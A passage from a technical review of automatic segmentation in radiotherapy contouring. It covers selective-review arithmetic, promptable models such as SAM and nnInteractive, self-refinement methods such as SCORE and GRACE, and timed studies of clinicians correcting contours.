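The middle row assumes a perfect error detector, which doesn't exist. The reviewer still had to open the 70% of slices that contained an error. The three minutes saved come to about 1.8 seconds per opened slice, so if jumping to each one takes longer than that, reviewing every slice in order is faster. A more accurate segmentation model would leave fewer slices to open and make the detector more useful.

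Sorting by dose saved more time, partly because the reviewer did not open some slices and so never corrected the errors in them. For the brainstem, the reviewer saw only 20% of the errors. Missing the rest would be acceptable only if they were harmless, which the simulation did not test. Chaves-de-Plaza and colleagues suggest presenting neighbouring slices in groups, which might reduce the confusion.

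### What selective review would leave unopened

Selective review means opening only the cases that the software flags. NICE's guidance requires a professional to review every contour, so NHS departments using the approved products cannot skip unflagged cases. We can still calculate what any selective review scheme would have to achieve.

Let $N$ be the number of cases, $p$ the share with a clinically relevant error, $s$ the sensitivity and $f$ the false-alarm rate. Assuming one error per affected case,

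$$\text{cases opened}=N\,[\,ps+(1-p)f\,]$$

$$\text{errors never opened}=Np\,(1-s)$$

Suppose 5% of 1,000 cases contain a segmentation error, and the software has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. It would flag 40 cases with errors and 95 without. Reviewers who open only the flagged cases would check 135 and miss 10 of the 50 errors. The 5% error rate is plausible because the expert in the brain MRI study rejected 4.9% of segmentations after nearly unusable scans were excluded. The other inputs are illustrative.

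Reviewers also miss errors in the cases they open. The table uses an assumed miss rate of 20%, close to the 19% reported for prostate cases in the OSAIRIS evaluation.

| Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Cases opened | Errors never opened | Errors missed in opened cases | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | – | 1,000 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 90% | 30% | 330 | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| 80% | 10% | 135 | 10 | 8 | 18 |
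| 60% | 2% | 49 | 20 | 6 | 26 |

Selective review could match full review if reviewers used the time saved to check flagged cases more carefully. If flagging had 90% sensitivity, they would need to cut their miss rate from 20% to 11%. At 80% sensitivity, they would need to catch every flagged error, because the 10 errors in unopened cases would equal the number missed under full review.

A new scanner could greatly increase the number of missed errors without adding much to reviewers' workload. If errors rose to 15% of cases and sensitivity fell to 50%, reviewers would open 160 cases instead of 135, but the errors they miss would rise from 10 to 75. The department would notice this increase only if it also checked a random sample of unflagged cases.

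Flags can also help when reviewers still check every case. At 80% sensitivity, the software flags 40 of the 50 errors. If flagging halves the miss rate for those errors from 20% to 10%, reviewers miss four of them. They missed 10 of the 50 without flags, so the total falls only if they miss fewer than six of the ten unflagged errors. The reduced editing in Lund is a reason to measure the miss rates for both flagged and unflagged errors, using planted errors that include some the software fails to flag.

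The formulas also apply to slices. Errors often extend over several neighbouring slices, so a reviewer who checks the slices around a flagged one will probably find some unflagged errors.

### Accept, query or defer

A flag shows that a contour may be wrong, but not what to do about it. In the September 2026 perspective, Zhu proposes that software choose between three actions:

- **Accept** the current segmentation.
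- **Query** the clinician, with a small request such as a click or a short boundary correction at one place.
- **Defer** the case to full review.

The choice depends partly on whether a small correction could repair the error. Zhu defines the correctable set as all acceptable segmentations that the software could reach with the permitted kinds of correction in the clinician's remaining time. If the set is empty, no query can help, and the software should defer the case unless the current segmentation is already acceptable.

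A large error can be easier to repair than a small one. One click may remove a stray contour far from the organ, but no click can settle a nearly correct tumour contour when experts disagree about where the tumour ends. A click also gives the software very little information. It can help the software choose between two plausible borders, but it cannot make up for a general mismatch between the model and a new scanner's images. Whether a case can be corrected therefore depends on the tool and the time allowed as well as the image.

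A query is worthwhile only if its expected benefit exceeds its cost:

$$\text{value of query}=C_{\text{now}}-\mathbb{E}[C_{\text{after}}]-c$$

Here $C_{\text{now}}$ is the lower of the expected costs of accepting and deferring, $\mathbb{E}[C_{\text{after}}]$ is the lower expected cost once the clinician has answered, averaged over the possible answers, and $c$ is the cost of asking. Suppose a contour has a 30% chance of a relevant error, and the department treats such an error as equivalent to 40 minutes of staff time. The expected cost of accepting is then $0.3 \times 40 = 12$ minutes. The expected cost of deferring is 10 minutes, including the risk that the full review misses something, so $C_{\text{now}}=10$.

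A click takes half a minute. Suppose it has an 80% chance of lowering the cost of accepting to 2 minutes, and that the case otherwise still needs a 10-minute full review. The expected cost after the click is $0.8\times2+0.2\times10=3.6$ minutes, so the query is worth $10-3.6-0.5=5.9$ minutes. If no click can produce an acceptable contour, the cost stays at 10 minutes and the query is worth $-0.5$ minutes, so the software should defer.

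These numbers are hard to obtain because nobody knows the correct contour in advance. The software therefore cannot calculate the correctable set and has to estimate whether a repair is possible. Zhu suggests training the estimator on simulated corrections and assuming that clinicians' responses will be relatively unhelpful until their real responses are known. The estimate could fail on unfamiliar scanners for the same reasons an uncertainty map could.

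No clinical study has tested Zhu's proposed accept, query or defer rule. The perspective article outlines a first trial, using existing scans and simulated users, to check whether the repairability estimate works at hospitals outside the training data and adds anything to an ordinary quality score. If it doesn't, Zhu says, the framework fails. The article reports no results from such a trial, and even a good result would not account for the time real clinicians spend searching the scan and adjusting the display.

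## How automatic prompting and self-refinement work

A clinician still has to correct an error after it is flagged. Automatic prompting and self-refinement are meant to reduce that work. Automatic prompting uses software to supply the click, box or phrase that a person would otherwise give to a segmentation model. Self-refinement uses software to revise a finished mask before anyone reviews it.

### From a click to a mask

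A promptable model segments whatever the user points to. The best-known example is the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Meta released in 2023 and trained on 11 million ordinary images. MedSAM is a version trained further on medical images. Movahedisefat, Fateh and Mohammadi (2026), in *Enhancing MedSAM with a Lightweight Box Predictor for Medical Image Segmentation*, describe its three parts:

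1. The image encoder turns the scan into a coarse grid of numbers. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each with 256 numbers that describe a patch of 16 by 16 pixels and its surroundings.
2. The prompt encoder turns the position of a click, or the corners of a box, into numbers that the model can combine with the grid.
3. The mask decoder combines the two and gives each pixel a probability of belonging to the target.

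The image encoder does most of the computing but runs only once per image. A new click reruns only the two smaller parts, so the mask changes almost immediately.

A single click can be ambiguous, so SAM produces several candidate masks and scores each one. For example, a click on a kidney tumour might be meant to select the tumour or the whole kidney. A box is usually clearer because it also shows the target's size.

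To correct a mask, the user adds another click. For example, if the liver mask has spread into the stomach, the user places a negative click on the stomach to exclude it. The model then computes a new mask from the image, the old mask and the clicks. Interactive models learn to do this from simulated users. During training, a script compares the current mask with the reference and places the next click inside an error. Because the model recalculates the mask, a click can also change the border elsewhere, and the reviewer has to check more than the corrected spot.

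SAM works on single images, so an organ that spans 60 slices could need 60 prompts. nnInteractive, released in 2025, uses a three-dimensional network. The user clicks, scribbles or draws a box on one slice, and the network outlines the structure through the whole volume. The network receives the prompts as extra volumes, aligned with the scan, that mark where the user drew. It also receives the current mask as a volume. A corrective click on one slice can therefore also repair neighbouring slices.

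This can save a lot of drawing, though the remaining work may still be considerable. *Resource-Efficient Automatic Refinement of Segmentations via Weak Supervision from Light Feedback* (de Langlais, Billot and colleagues, 2025) compares manual correction with nnInteractive on CT scans of the humerus, the upper arm bone. On five scans of the whole bone, manual correction took an hour and a half per scan and gave a mean Dice of 0.979, while nnInteractive took 25 minutes and gave 0.986. The scans were unusually detailed, with up to about 1,400 slices, and the article does not report how many people were timed.

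### What counts as automatic

An ordinary U-Net needs no prompt and automatically outlines the organs it learned during training. Automatic prompting uses a model that accepts prompts and adds software to generate them for each scan, as a click, a box or the equivalent numbers. A text prompt such as "left kidney" is partly manual, since someone chooses it once and the system can reuse it for every patient.

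Experiments often replace a person's clicks with a simulated prompt, which a script calculates from the reference mask. A hospital could not use such a script, because a new patient has no reference mask.

A model that takes no prompt is at no disadvantage if the target is obvious. Movahedisefat and colleagues also tested SAM2UNet, which uses the image encoder of SAM's successor but takes no prompt. It had the highest Dice of all the models on lung CT, 0.987, but scored only 0.278 on abdominal CT, because the images contained several organs and there was no prompt to specify which one to outline. The abdominal result is weak evidence about prompt-free contouring in radiotherapy, where the network normally has a separate output for each organ.

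### Predicting a prompt from the image

Early attempts to remove the click generated the prompt automatically. AutoSAM (2023) replaced the prompt encoder with a network that calculates the numbers representing the prompt from the image, and Sam2Rad (2025) also learns to predict prompts from image features. *SARFA* (Ward and Imran, 2026) groups both with methods that make SAM more autonomous.

Movahedisefat and colleagues take a smaller step. Their system still needs one click but predicts a box from it:

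1. The software takes the five-by-five block of grid cells around the click, which covers 80 by 80 pixels.
2. A small network converts the block's 6,400 numbers into four: the box's width, its height, and how far its centre lies from the click in each direction.
3. MedSAM segments the image using the predicted box, with or without the original click.

Training penalises errors in the box's coordinates and poor overlap between the predicted box and the correct one. The test covered four public datasets. The table gives the Dice scores after the researchers had also retrained MedSAM's prompt encoder and mask decoder on each one.

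| Images | Click only | Predicted box | Box from the reference mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours, ultrasound | 0.877 | 0.890 | 0.958 |
| Abdominal organs, CT | 0.917 | 0.931 | 0.960 |
| Brain tumours, MRI | 0.875 | 0.879 | 0.932 |
| Lungs, CT | 0.979 | 0.982 | 0.986 |

When MedSAM's decoder had been retrained on clicks, the predicted box improved Dice by at most 0.015. Without that retraining, the box raised Dice from 0.08 to 0.76 for breast tumours. Most of that gain came from giving MedSAM the type of prompt it had mainly been trained on, since it could barely use a click. A department could get nearly the same benefit by retraining the decoder on clicks.

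Small targets remained difficult. Among the smallest quarter of targets, 33% of the predicted boxes had more than twice the correct area, compared with none among the largest quarter. The decoder often corrected for oversized boxes, and only 6.5% of the small targets had a mask more than twice the correct size.

### Deriving prompts from a few labelled examples

Software can also find the target by comparing a new scan with one that someone has already outlined. An image encoder turns both scans into grids of features. If $f_j$ are the features of cell $j$ in the example and $R$ is the set of cells inside the outlined organ, their average is a template for the organ:

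$$c=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{j\in R} f_j,\qquad s_i=\frac{f_i\cdot c}{\|f_i\|\,\|c\|}$$

The similarity $s_i$ measures how closely cell $i$ of the new scan matches the template, where 1 is a perfect match. The software places positive clicks where the similarity is high and negative clicks where it is low, then passes them to SAM.

A single average works for a uniform organ but not for one with varied tissue. MAUP, a 2025 method, splits the features into several clusters so that the clicks cover different parts of the organ. It adds prompts where the match is uncertain and adjusts them to the complexity of the target. MAUP needs no training on medical images because it takes its features from DINOv2 and its masks from SAM, two models trained on natural images.

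This method can confuse similar tissues because they have similar features. If cells in the liver score about 0.90 and cells in the spleen 0.85, a cut-off of 0.80 puts clicks in both. An advantage is that a hospital with a new scanner could supply an example from that scanner. The example has to be correct because every new patient's prompts depend on it.

### Naming the structure in words

SAM 3, the latest model in the series, accepts a short phrase as a prompt. A text encoder turns the phrase into numbers, the model combines them with the image features, and a detector looks for every object that matches. Another part of the model then outlines each object. A user could in theory type "lesion" once and get a mask for every lesion in an image.

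Two studies suggest that a text prompt alone rarely works on medical scans. Xu, Udupa and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Segment Anything Model 3 for Concept-Driven Lesion Segmentation in Medical Images*, gave SAM 3 the word "lesion" on ten datasets of MRI and CT volumes. The mean Dice was below 0.12 on seven of them and 0.007 for brain metastases. When they added a box from the reference mask around one lesion on the slice, the scores rose to between 0.65 and 0.91.

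In *MedSAM3*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) retrained SAM 3's detector on medical images paired with phrases of up to three words. The table compares the retrained model with a U-Net, which needs no prompt.

| Images | Phrase only | Phrase and reference box | U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours, ultrasound | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Optic cup, retinal photographs | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Skin lesions, photographs | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
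| Polyps, endoscopy | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

MedSAM3 beat the U-Net on all four datasets, but only with a box calculated from the correct answer. With the phrase alone, it did much worse than the U-Net.

The wording of the prompt also matters. On microscope images, the original SAM 3 scored zero for "nuclei" and 0.68 for "cell". On abdominal CT, the word "liver" often produced an outline of the lungs. A reviewer would notice this error quickly, but it shows that the model had not connected the word with the organ.

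Text prompts can work much better than they did with SAM 3. *Text-Guided Refinement of Multi-sequence Glioma Subregion Segmentation with a Vision-Language Foundation Model* (Eidex, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested VoxTell, a model pretrained on three-dimensional medical scans. Given phrases such as "enhancing brain tumor", VoxTell reached a mean Dice of 0.774 for three parts of glioma, a type of brain tumour, but only 0.527 across four related groups of brain tumours. VoxTell's pretraining had included these public datasets, so it may score even lower than 0.527 at a new hospital.

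### Training on ranked candidate masks

SARFA uses the fact that SAM can produce several masks for the same image. Ward and Imran train it to prefer the mask whose contents most resemble those of the reference:

1. The model generates a set of candidate masks without a click from the user.
2. Software measures the brightness, texture and shape of the region inside each candidate. These measurements are called radiomic features.
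3. It compares them with the same measurements from the reference mask and picks the closest candidate and the most distant one.
4. Training raises the score that SAM gives the closest candidate relative to the most distant one.

The last step uses direct preference optimization, a method first developed for language models. Let $p^+$ and $p^-$ be the probabilities that the current model assigns to the best and worst candidates, and $r^+$ and $r^-$ those from a frozen copy of the original model. Training reduces the loss

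$$L=-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{p^+}{p^-}-\ln\frac{r^+}{r^-}\right]\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that converts a raw score into a probability and $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference. If the original model rated the two candidates equally, the loss starts at 0.693. With $\beta=0.1$, it falls to 0.626 once the current model gives the best candidate four times the probability of the worst. After training, the system combines the candidates into a weighted average.

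Ward and Imran tested SARFA on lung nodules that four radiologists had outlined on CT, and on brain tumours on MRI. The measure closest to ordinary Dice is the best match between the candidate masks and the reference. On this measure, SARFA scored 0.774 for lung nodules, compared with 0.772 for P²SAM, a similar earlier method, and 0.814 for PixelSeg, which does not use SAM. For brain tumours, SARFA scored 0.458 and P²SAM 0.446. SARFA improved more on measures of how well the whole set of masks reflects the range of expert opinion.

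The gain in best match is too small to be important. Running the ranking step every 15 training steps instead of every 10 lowered the best match for lung nodules from 0.73 to 0.33, a far larger change than the difference between SARFA and P²SAM. The measure also depends on picking the best of 16 candidates by comparing them with the reference. A clinician would have to choose without the reference or accept the weighted average.

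### How simulated prompts inflate results

A prompt calculated from the reference mask can give the model information it would not otherwise have. A tight box gives the target's position and size. A box on every slice that contains a tumour also shows where the tumour begins and ends, which is where reviewers often find contours that are too long or too short. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that identifying an example lesion on each slice would be inefficient and possibly impractical in a clinic.

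Simulated clicks are also too accurate. Movahedisefat and colleagues start at the centre of the target and shift the click by a random distance of up to

$$d=\tfrac12\sqrt{0.3\,\bar A}$$

in each direction, where $\bar A$ is the average area of the targets in the dataset. For an average area of 10,000 pixels, $d$ is 27 pixels, while a circle of that area has a radius of 56 pixels. Most clicks therefore land well inside an average-sized target. If a click falls outside, the script draws a new one inside. The simulated user never clicks on the wrong structure, never overlooks a tumour and never spends time searching for it.

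For breast tumours, the predicted box scored 0.068 lower in Dice than the reference box, a gap five times as large as the predicted box's improvement over a click. This estimate covers only the quality of the box. The predicted box started from a simulated click, so real use could lower the score further.

Written corrections have the same problem. Eidex and colleagues trained VoxTell to respond to instructions such as "Shrink edema at the superior outer boundary". A script generated these instructions, even during testing, by comparing the model's first mask with the reference. Each instruction gave the direction, place and approximate size of an error.

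| Instruction | Dice, glioma | Dice, related tumours |
|---|---|---|
| None, original model | 0.774 | 0.527 |
| Correct | 0.796 | 0.550 |
| Blank | 0.762 | 0.520 |
| Opposite of the correct one | 0.770 | 0.504 |

Even with perfect instructions, Dice rose by only 0.022 on glioma. Retraining part of VoxTell without any instructions gave a Dice of 0.784, so the instructions may account for about half of the gain. For the related tumours, opposite instructions made the result worse than no intervention. A clinician would seldom give the exact opposite of the correct instruction, but could misjudge an unclear border.

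The model also produced its new segmentation from the scan and the text, without receiving its own first mask, so an instruction to preserve other regions could not guarantee that they stayed the same. On the related tumours, correct instructions improved the average for the separate parts but lowered the Dice for the whole tumour from 0.732 to 0.698.

### Self-refinement from quality scores

A self-refining system revises its mask without instructions from the reviewer. It can use the scan, patterns learned from earlier errors, or examples from other patients.

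SCORE, the method that de Langlais and colleagues developed, learns from brief ratings. Training such a system normally requires corrected masks, which take a long time to make. For SCORE, a person instead gives each region of a mask a score $q$ from 0 (unusable) to 5 (excellent) and states whether the mask is too small, too large or both. The ratings guide training in three ways:

- Inside the mask, away from the border, the network learns to leave the segmentation alone.
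- If the rating says that the mask is too small, the network learns to add voxels near the border, especially where the image suggests bone.
- If the mask is too large, the network learns to remove voxels near the border, especially where the image does not suggest bone.

The strength of the correction is $w=(5-q)/5$, where $q$ is the rating, so a rating of 4 gives a weight of 0.2 and a rating of 1 gives 0.8. After training, the network needs no ratings. It takes a new scan and its first mask and returns a revised mask in about five seconds.

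De Langlais and colleagues trained SCORE on 31 humerus scans from a hospital in Nice, using masks from TotalSegmentator, a widely used model that outlines many structures on CT.

| Test scans | Number | Dice before | Dice after | 95th-percentile Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole humerus, Nice | 5 | 0.924 | 0.962 | 2.1 to 1.4 mm |
| Shoulder end, Nice | 35 | 0.937 | 0.970 | 2.0 to 1.2 mm |
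| Elbow end, public dataset | 85 | 0.919 | 0.930 | 5.5 to 5.4 mm |

Dice improved only about a third as much on the public dataset as in Nice. The public scans came from another source and showed the other end of the bone, so the study cannot separate the effect of the scanner from that of the anatomy. The large distances in the public dataset hardly changed, probably because SCORE concentrates on a narrow band around the existing border. It learns little about restoring a missing end of the bone or deleting a distant fragment.

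Rating a training scan took about 4 minutes, while segmenting one took an hour and a half. For 31 scans, that is about 2 hours instead of 46. This saves time for the people who train the model but not for those who check its output. The ratings might be easy to collect during routine review, but a reviewer who overlooks an error would give the mask a 5, and the network would then learn to preserve the error.

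### Self-refinement from similar patients

GRACE, which Marcianò, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Correction for Generalist Medical Image Segmentation*, developed, corrects a mask with the help of another patient's verified mask:

1. Software stores verified masks with a numerical description of each one. The main version has 3,913 entries.
2. For a new patient, it describes the scan and the first mask in the same way and retrieves the stored case of the same organ with the most similar description. The user or the system has to say which organ it is.
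3. A correction network receives the new mask and the retrieved mask as an example of a plausible shape, and in one version the new scan too. It then produces a revised mask.

Marcianò and colleagues trained the correction network on artificially damaged masks, with pieces removed, borders shifted and stray fragments added, so that it would not become specialized to one model's errors. The table gives the results for the version of GRACE that performed best when the initial masks were good.

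| Source of the first mask | Dice before | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net trained briefly on a tenth of the data | 0.386 | +0.342 |
| MedSAM2, with a box from the reference mask | 0.727 | +0.083 |
| SegResNet, trained on all the data | 0.793 | +0.024 |
| TotalSegmentator | 0.932 | +0.008 |

GRACE helped most with masks that were too poor for clinical use. On TotalSegmentator's masks, the standard deviation of the change was 0.016, twice the average improvement. If the changes were roughly normally distributed, about 31% of these masks would have gotten worse.

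The correction also depends strongly on the retrieved case. In a test with badly damaged masks, Dice rose from 0.660 to 0.755 with a random example of the same organ and to 0.815 with the most similar one. It reached 0.881 with the patient's own reference mask, which a clinic could never use as the example but which gives an upper limit on what better retrieval could achieve.

An example from another patient could mislead the system if the current patient's anatomy is unusual. Most stored cases will show the oesophagus following its usual course, so if a tumour has pushed it aside, the correction might move a correct contour back towards that course. Average Dice would be a poor measure of performance on such cases.

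Marcianò and colleagues tested GRACE on three datasets held out of both training and the stored collection. Dice rose by between 0.006 and 0.079, and the gains were again smallest where the first mask was best. GRACE's data already covered the organs and scan types in these datasets, so this was a fair test of new hospitals but not of a new kind of scan.

Without any MRI in its training or its collection, GRACE raised the Dice score of liver masks on MRI from 0.515 to 0.599, a gain of 0.084, compared with a gain of 0.349 when training had included MRI. On heart ultrasound, a version without ultrasound lowered Dice from 0.438 to 0.236. Automatic refinement can therefore make masks much worse when used outside its intended scope, and a department would have to test the refiner as carefully as the model that draws the first contour.

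### Learning from clinicians' corrections

Every approved contour could help improve later ones. A system can retrain the model on it, add it to a collection like GRACE's, or pass it to the model at the same patient's next treatment session.

Retraining changes the model's weights. Xu and colleagues tried several ways of retraining SAM 3 with 85 annotated scans of brain metastases. The most successful method kept the original weights fixed and trained small added layers, called adapters. This raised Dice from 0.773 to 0.830, but the 95th-percentile Hausdorff distance also rose, from 4.2 to 5.4 voxels, so some large local errors probably became worse. The annotations came from a research dataset, and corrections from routine work would be less consistent.

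Adding cases to a collection takes effect without retraining. Marcianò and colleagues removed one organ at a time from GRACE's training, then added between 118 and 302 verified masks of that organ to the collection. Dice improved by an average of 0.20 across four organs or parts of organs, from a very low start of 0.149. Because the network stays the same, its version number might not change even though its contours have. A department would need to treat each addition as a software update and rerun its library of test scans.

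Earlier contours of the same patient can be especially useful in adaptive radiotherapy. Xu and colleagues gave SAM 3 the MRI scan and the oncologists' tumour contour from the previous session. Dice rose from 0.74 to 0.85 for brain tumours, from 0.76 to 0.84 for liver tumours and from 0.80 to 0.84 for a mixed set of abdominal tumours, including some in the liver, pancreas and kidneys. The model still received a box from the reference mask, so the system was not fully automatic.

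All three methods can spread a mistake. If an oncologist leaves out part of a tumour in the first session, the model may leave it out in the second, and the reviewer then sees a contour that matches the previous one. The same part could then be missing at every session. In a shared collection, one wrong mask can affect every patient with a similar scan. After retraining, an error the model has learned can affect every patient.

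In the Essen study of bladder targets, physicians left about 70% of the original error after editing, which suggests how an error could persist through retraining. Suppose a model stops 10 mm short of the end of an organ and reviewers always leave 70% of the gap. The approved contours will be 7 mm short. A model that learns from them will also stop 7 mm short, and the next approved contours will be 4.9 mm short. After a third round, the gap will be 3.4 mm. Contours drawn without seeing the software's version could remove the error in one round.

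If reviewers tolerate gaps below 5 mm, they will stop editing after the second round, and the remaining error will become permanent. Despite this error, an audit would show almost no edits, and the retrained model would agree nearly perfectly with the approved contours. Some edits also reflect personal habits, like those of the Groningen therapists who included the lips in the cheek lining. A department that wants to retrain a model on corrections therefore needs someone to select and check them first, and an independent reference to test the retrained model.

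Errors can also spread within a single scan. Xu and colleagues passed each slice's mask to the model as a hint for the next slice. The 95th-percentile Hausdorff distance worsened in four of six datasets, and for liver tumours it nearly doubled, from 5.4 to 10.6 voxels, while Dice stayed the same. When a tumour ends between one slice and the next, the hint from the first slice can produce a false outline on the second.

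### Unseen scanners and clinicians' time

The evidence for these methods comes mainly from stored public datasets, as the table shows.

| Method | Scans from new sources | Human time recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Box predictor | No, each dataset supplied both training and test images | None |
| MedSAM3 | No, same arrangement | None |
| SARFA | No, same arrangement | None |
| SAM 3 with "lesion" | Yes, SAM 3 had no training on most of these datasets, as far as is known | None |
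| VoxTell with instructions | No, its original training included the public datasets | None |
| SCORE | Partly, one public dataset | Rating and correcting scans |
| GRACE | Yes, three datasets, plus tests on new scan types | None |

None of these tests changed only the scanner while keeping the same patients, so they cannot show how much of the drop in accuracy the scanner caused. A method that chooses prompts by estimating its own uncertainty could also become overconfident on images from an unfamiliar scanner, as uncertainty maps can. The times for SCORE include making ratings and corrections but not inspecting the refined masks.

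## Testing whether automatic prompting saves checking work

Automatic prompting saves checking work only if clinicians finish a case sooner and miss no more errors than before. *Is the medical image segmentation problem solved?* (2025), a survey of the field, calls total human time per study the most meaningful measure of a segmentation model. It adds that very few papers have measured it, particularly for foundation models. Most available timings come from tools that a person prompts by hand.

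### Timed studies of human prompting

The lung tumour tool that Trimpl and colleagues tested cut drawing time by 23% but left observation time unchanged, so the average case took 19 minutes instead of 22. Mean drawing time, calculated from the published shares of time spent drawing, fell by about a third, from about 7.3 to 4.9 minutes, so the 23% may be the average of the percentage reductions in individual cases. Results varied widely, from 79% less drawing time for one clinician on one tumour to 106% more for a different clinician on another. The clinicians had only the CT and PET scans, so the times don't include reading a patient's notes.

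While that tool helps to draw a new contour, Mody tested an "AI pencil" for correcting an existing one. It turns a scribble on one slice into a three-dimensional change to a head and neck tumour contour. Four radiation oncologists corrected the same six patients' contours with the pencil and with an ordinary brush, at least a week apart. The pencil was faster in all 24 comparisons, by 16% to 97%, and saved an average of about four and a half minutes. The scans came from a French clinic that had supplied no training data, so the result is some evidence that a human-prompted tool can save time at a new site.

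Mody chose five of the six patients because their first contours were poor. For the sixth, whose first contour was good, the oncologists saved only 29 to 138 seconds. Mody describes total time as made up of interactions, drawing and scrolling. He did not capture the pauses in which users studied the result of their last edit, so the timings may leave out part of the checking.

Some of the checking also increased. The oncologists scrolled through more slices with the pencil than with the brush in 8 of 24 comparisons, and seven less experienced users did so in 27 of 42. This is probably because the pencil can change slices the user has not drawn on, whereas the brush changes only the slice on the screen. The study cannot show whether the oncologists missed more errors, because their own final contours served as the reference. The two contours that an oncologist made of the same tumour had an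 average Dice score of only 0.72 to 0.87, depending on the patient.

*Multi-Metric Clinical Validation of an Auto-Contour Refinement Tool in Head-and-Neck Radiotherapy* (Scharn, 2026), a Delft thesis, tested the same pencil with six students at Leiden University Medical Center. The students corrected six tumours while the correct contour was visible on the screen. Scharn left one student out of the main analysis. The other five made 27.4% of their total improvement in Dice in the first 5% of the session with the pencil, compared with 6.4% with the brush. But the final mean Dice was higher with the brush (0.948) than with the pencil (0.930).

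Scharn reports times as a percentage of the longer of two paired sessions, so the results don't show how many minutes the pencil saved. The times also leave out most of the work of checking, because the students could see where each error was and did not have to decide whether it mattered. Zhu makes a similar point about ScribblePrompt, another interactive tool, whose 16 test users were shown the target masks.

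The pencil's first scribble sometimes changed much more than the user intended. In one patient, every user tried to remove a falsely segmented piece above the tumour, but the model also removed correctly segmented tissue, lowering the median Dice from 0.865 to 0.759. In a separate test of single scribbles, more than ten slices from the scribble, the masks before and after it had a Dice of only about 0.6. Later scribbles had little effect on distant slices. A reviewer who had checked those slices before the first scribble would have to check them again.

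Qin and colleagues found a similar effect with simulated clicks on ultrasound. After a box prompt, the first corrective click lowered the average overlap of SAM2 from 73.1% to 66.6% and that of MedSAM2 from 71.5% to 68.6%. Both recovered by the third click, while their own model, SonoBase, improved from the first. They estimated user time by assuming four seconds for a box and two for each click, which leaves out the time needed to find the error.

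The critical review *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026) gives several reasons not to treat clicks as a measure of effort. In one image annotation study, people took about four seconds to decide that a mask needed no clicks. Later rounds of correction took longer, probably because the remaining errors were smaller and harder to find. Another study collected 475,544 real clicks and used them to build a more realistic simulated user, which needed about 5% to 29% more clicks than a conventional one to reach the same accuracy.

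Sporring also describes a study of RootPainter3D, in which one physician corrected heart contours on 933 CT scans while the model kept learning from the corrections. The last ten hearts took an average of 122 seconds each, compared with 421 seconds by hand. This timing includes inspection but leaves out pauses of 20 seconds or more. It also reflects the model at its best, after the physician had corrected more than 900 hearts.

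Experienced readers may gain less from prompting. In *Human and AI collaboration for pulmonary nodule segmentation*, Dong, Chi and colleagues (2026) asked five people to outline lung nodules by hand and by clicking with SAM. Clicking reduced the time by about 30% for a medical student and three people without medical training, but a radiologist with 12 years' experience was slightly slower with SAM. Accuracy improved for everyone, with Dice rising by 1.4 percentage points for the radiologist and 3.8 for the people without medical training.

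Dong and colleagues suggest that the radiologist was already fast and had to adjust to a new way of working. Practice may help. Over seven attempts at one scan, a senior radiologist went from 14 clicks to three, though familiarity with the nodule must have helped too. Without any prompt, SAM had a Dice score of only 0.45, so a person or other software still had to indicate where the nodule was.

Small samples make other results inconclusive. *Interactive Medical-SAM2 GUI* (2026) mentions a preliminary comparison in which four neurosurgeons outlined three brain tumours. Their mean interaction time was 10.1% lower with the prompted tool, but the difference was not statistically significant. For radiotherapy targets, *From Vision to Context* (2026) found only two studies of interactive prompting, and it reports their gains in Dice but no times. In one study, Dice rose from 0.72 to 0.86 after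 ten interactions.

### MISeg-Agent

In these studies a person decided where to click. An, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MISeg-Agent*, tested a system that looks for errors, generates corrective clicks and tries them out before a person approves anything. It works in five steps:

1. Software chooses a pretrained model that has performed well on the requested organ, and that model draws the first mask.
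2. A diagnosis network examines the scan and the mask and gives each voxel a score for missing tissue and a score for excess tissue.
3. Software places one click in each cluster of at least four suspicious voxels. The click is positive where tissue seems to be missing and negative where there seems to be too much.
4. nnInteractive, the three-dimensional promptable model, tries each click separately. Depending on how the mask changes, software accepts the click, rejects it or refers it to the user.
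5. The user accepts, rejects or moves the clicks, adds others if necessary, and previews their combined effect before approving the new mask. The diagnosis then starts again.

The fourth step has to allow for the fact that nnInteractive can change a mask even without a click. If $M$ is the current mask, $\bar M$ is the output without a click and $\tilde M$ is the output with one, then

$$\tilde M-M=(\bar M-M)+(\tilde M-\bar M)$$

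The first bracket is the change that would happen without the click, and the second is the change the click causes. The software examines both the second bracket and the complete new mask, because a helpful click does little good if nnInteractive damages the mask elsewhere.

An and colleagues used 1,194 public CT scans of the aorta, kidneys, liver, pancreas and spleen, and kept 120 for testing. They first measured what happened when nobody reviewed the clicks.

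| Input to nnInteractive | Clicks per case | Mean Dice |
|---|---|---|
| None (first mask left unchanged) | 0 | 0.927 |
| First mask only | 0 | 0.879 |
| First mask and every generated click | 18.6 | 0.701 |
| First mask and a few unscreened clicks | 1.7 | 0.870 |
| First mask and the same number of screened clicks | 1.7 | 0.892 |

Every form of automatic refinement made the masks worse on average, so a department would have done better to keep the first masks. Applying all the clicks lowered mean Dice from 0.927 to 0.701. Screening made the drop smaller.

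The generated clicks probably caused more of the damage than nnInteractive did. Without a first mask, nnInteractive reached a Dice of 0.928 when participants placed ten points per scan, but 0.369 with about 20 generated points per scan. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the software chose its points to repair a mask, not to outline an organ from scratch.

An and colleagues then had participants correct the same initial masks with the same number of clicks, either finding the errors and placing the clicks without help or using the full system. Mean Dice was 0.898 without help and 0.938 with the full system.

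Most of the 0.040 difference may come from avoiding damage to masks that were already good. The first masks in the automatic test averaged 0.927. If the matched comparison started from the same masks, the unaided participants made them worse by 0.029 and the assisted participants improved them by 0.011. An and colleagues note that nnInteractive recalculates the whole mask and can spoil parts that were correct. The trial had no group that used an ordinary brush, which leaves the rest of the mask unchanged, so it cannot show whether MISeg-Agent is better than the editing tools most departments already have.

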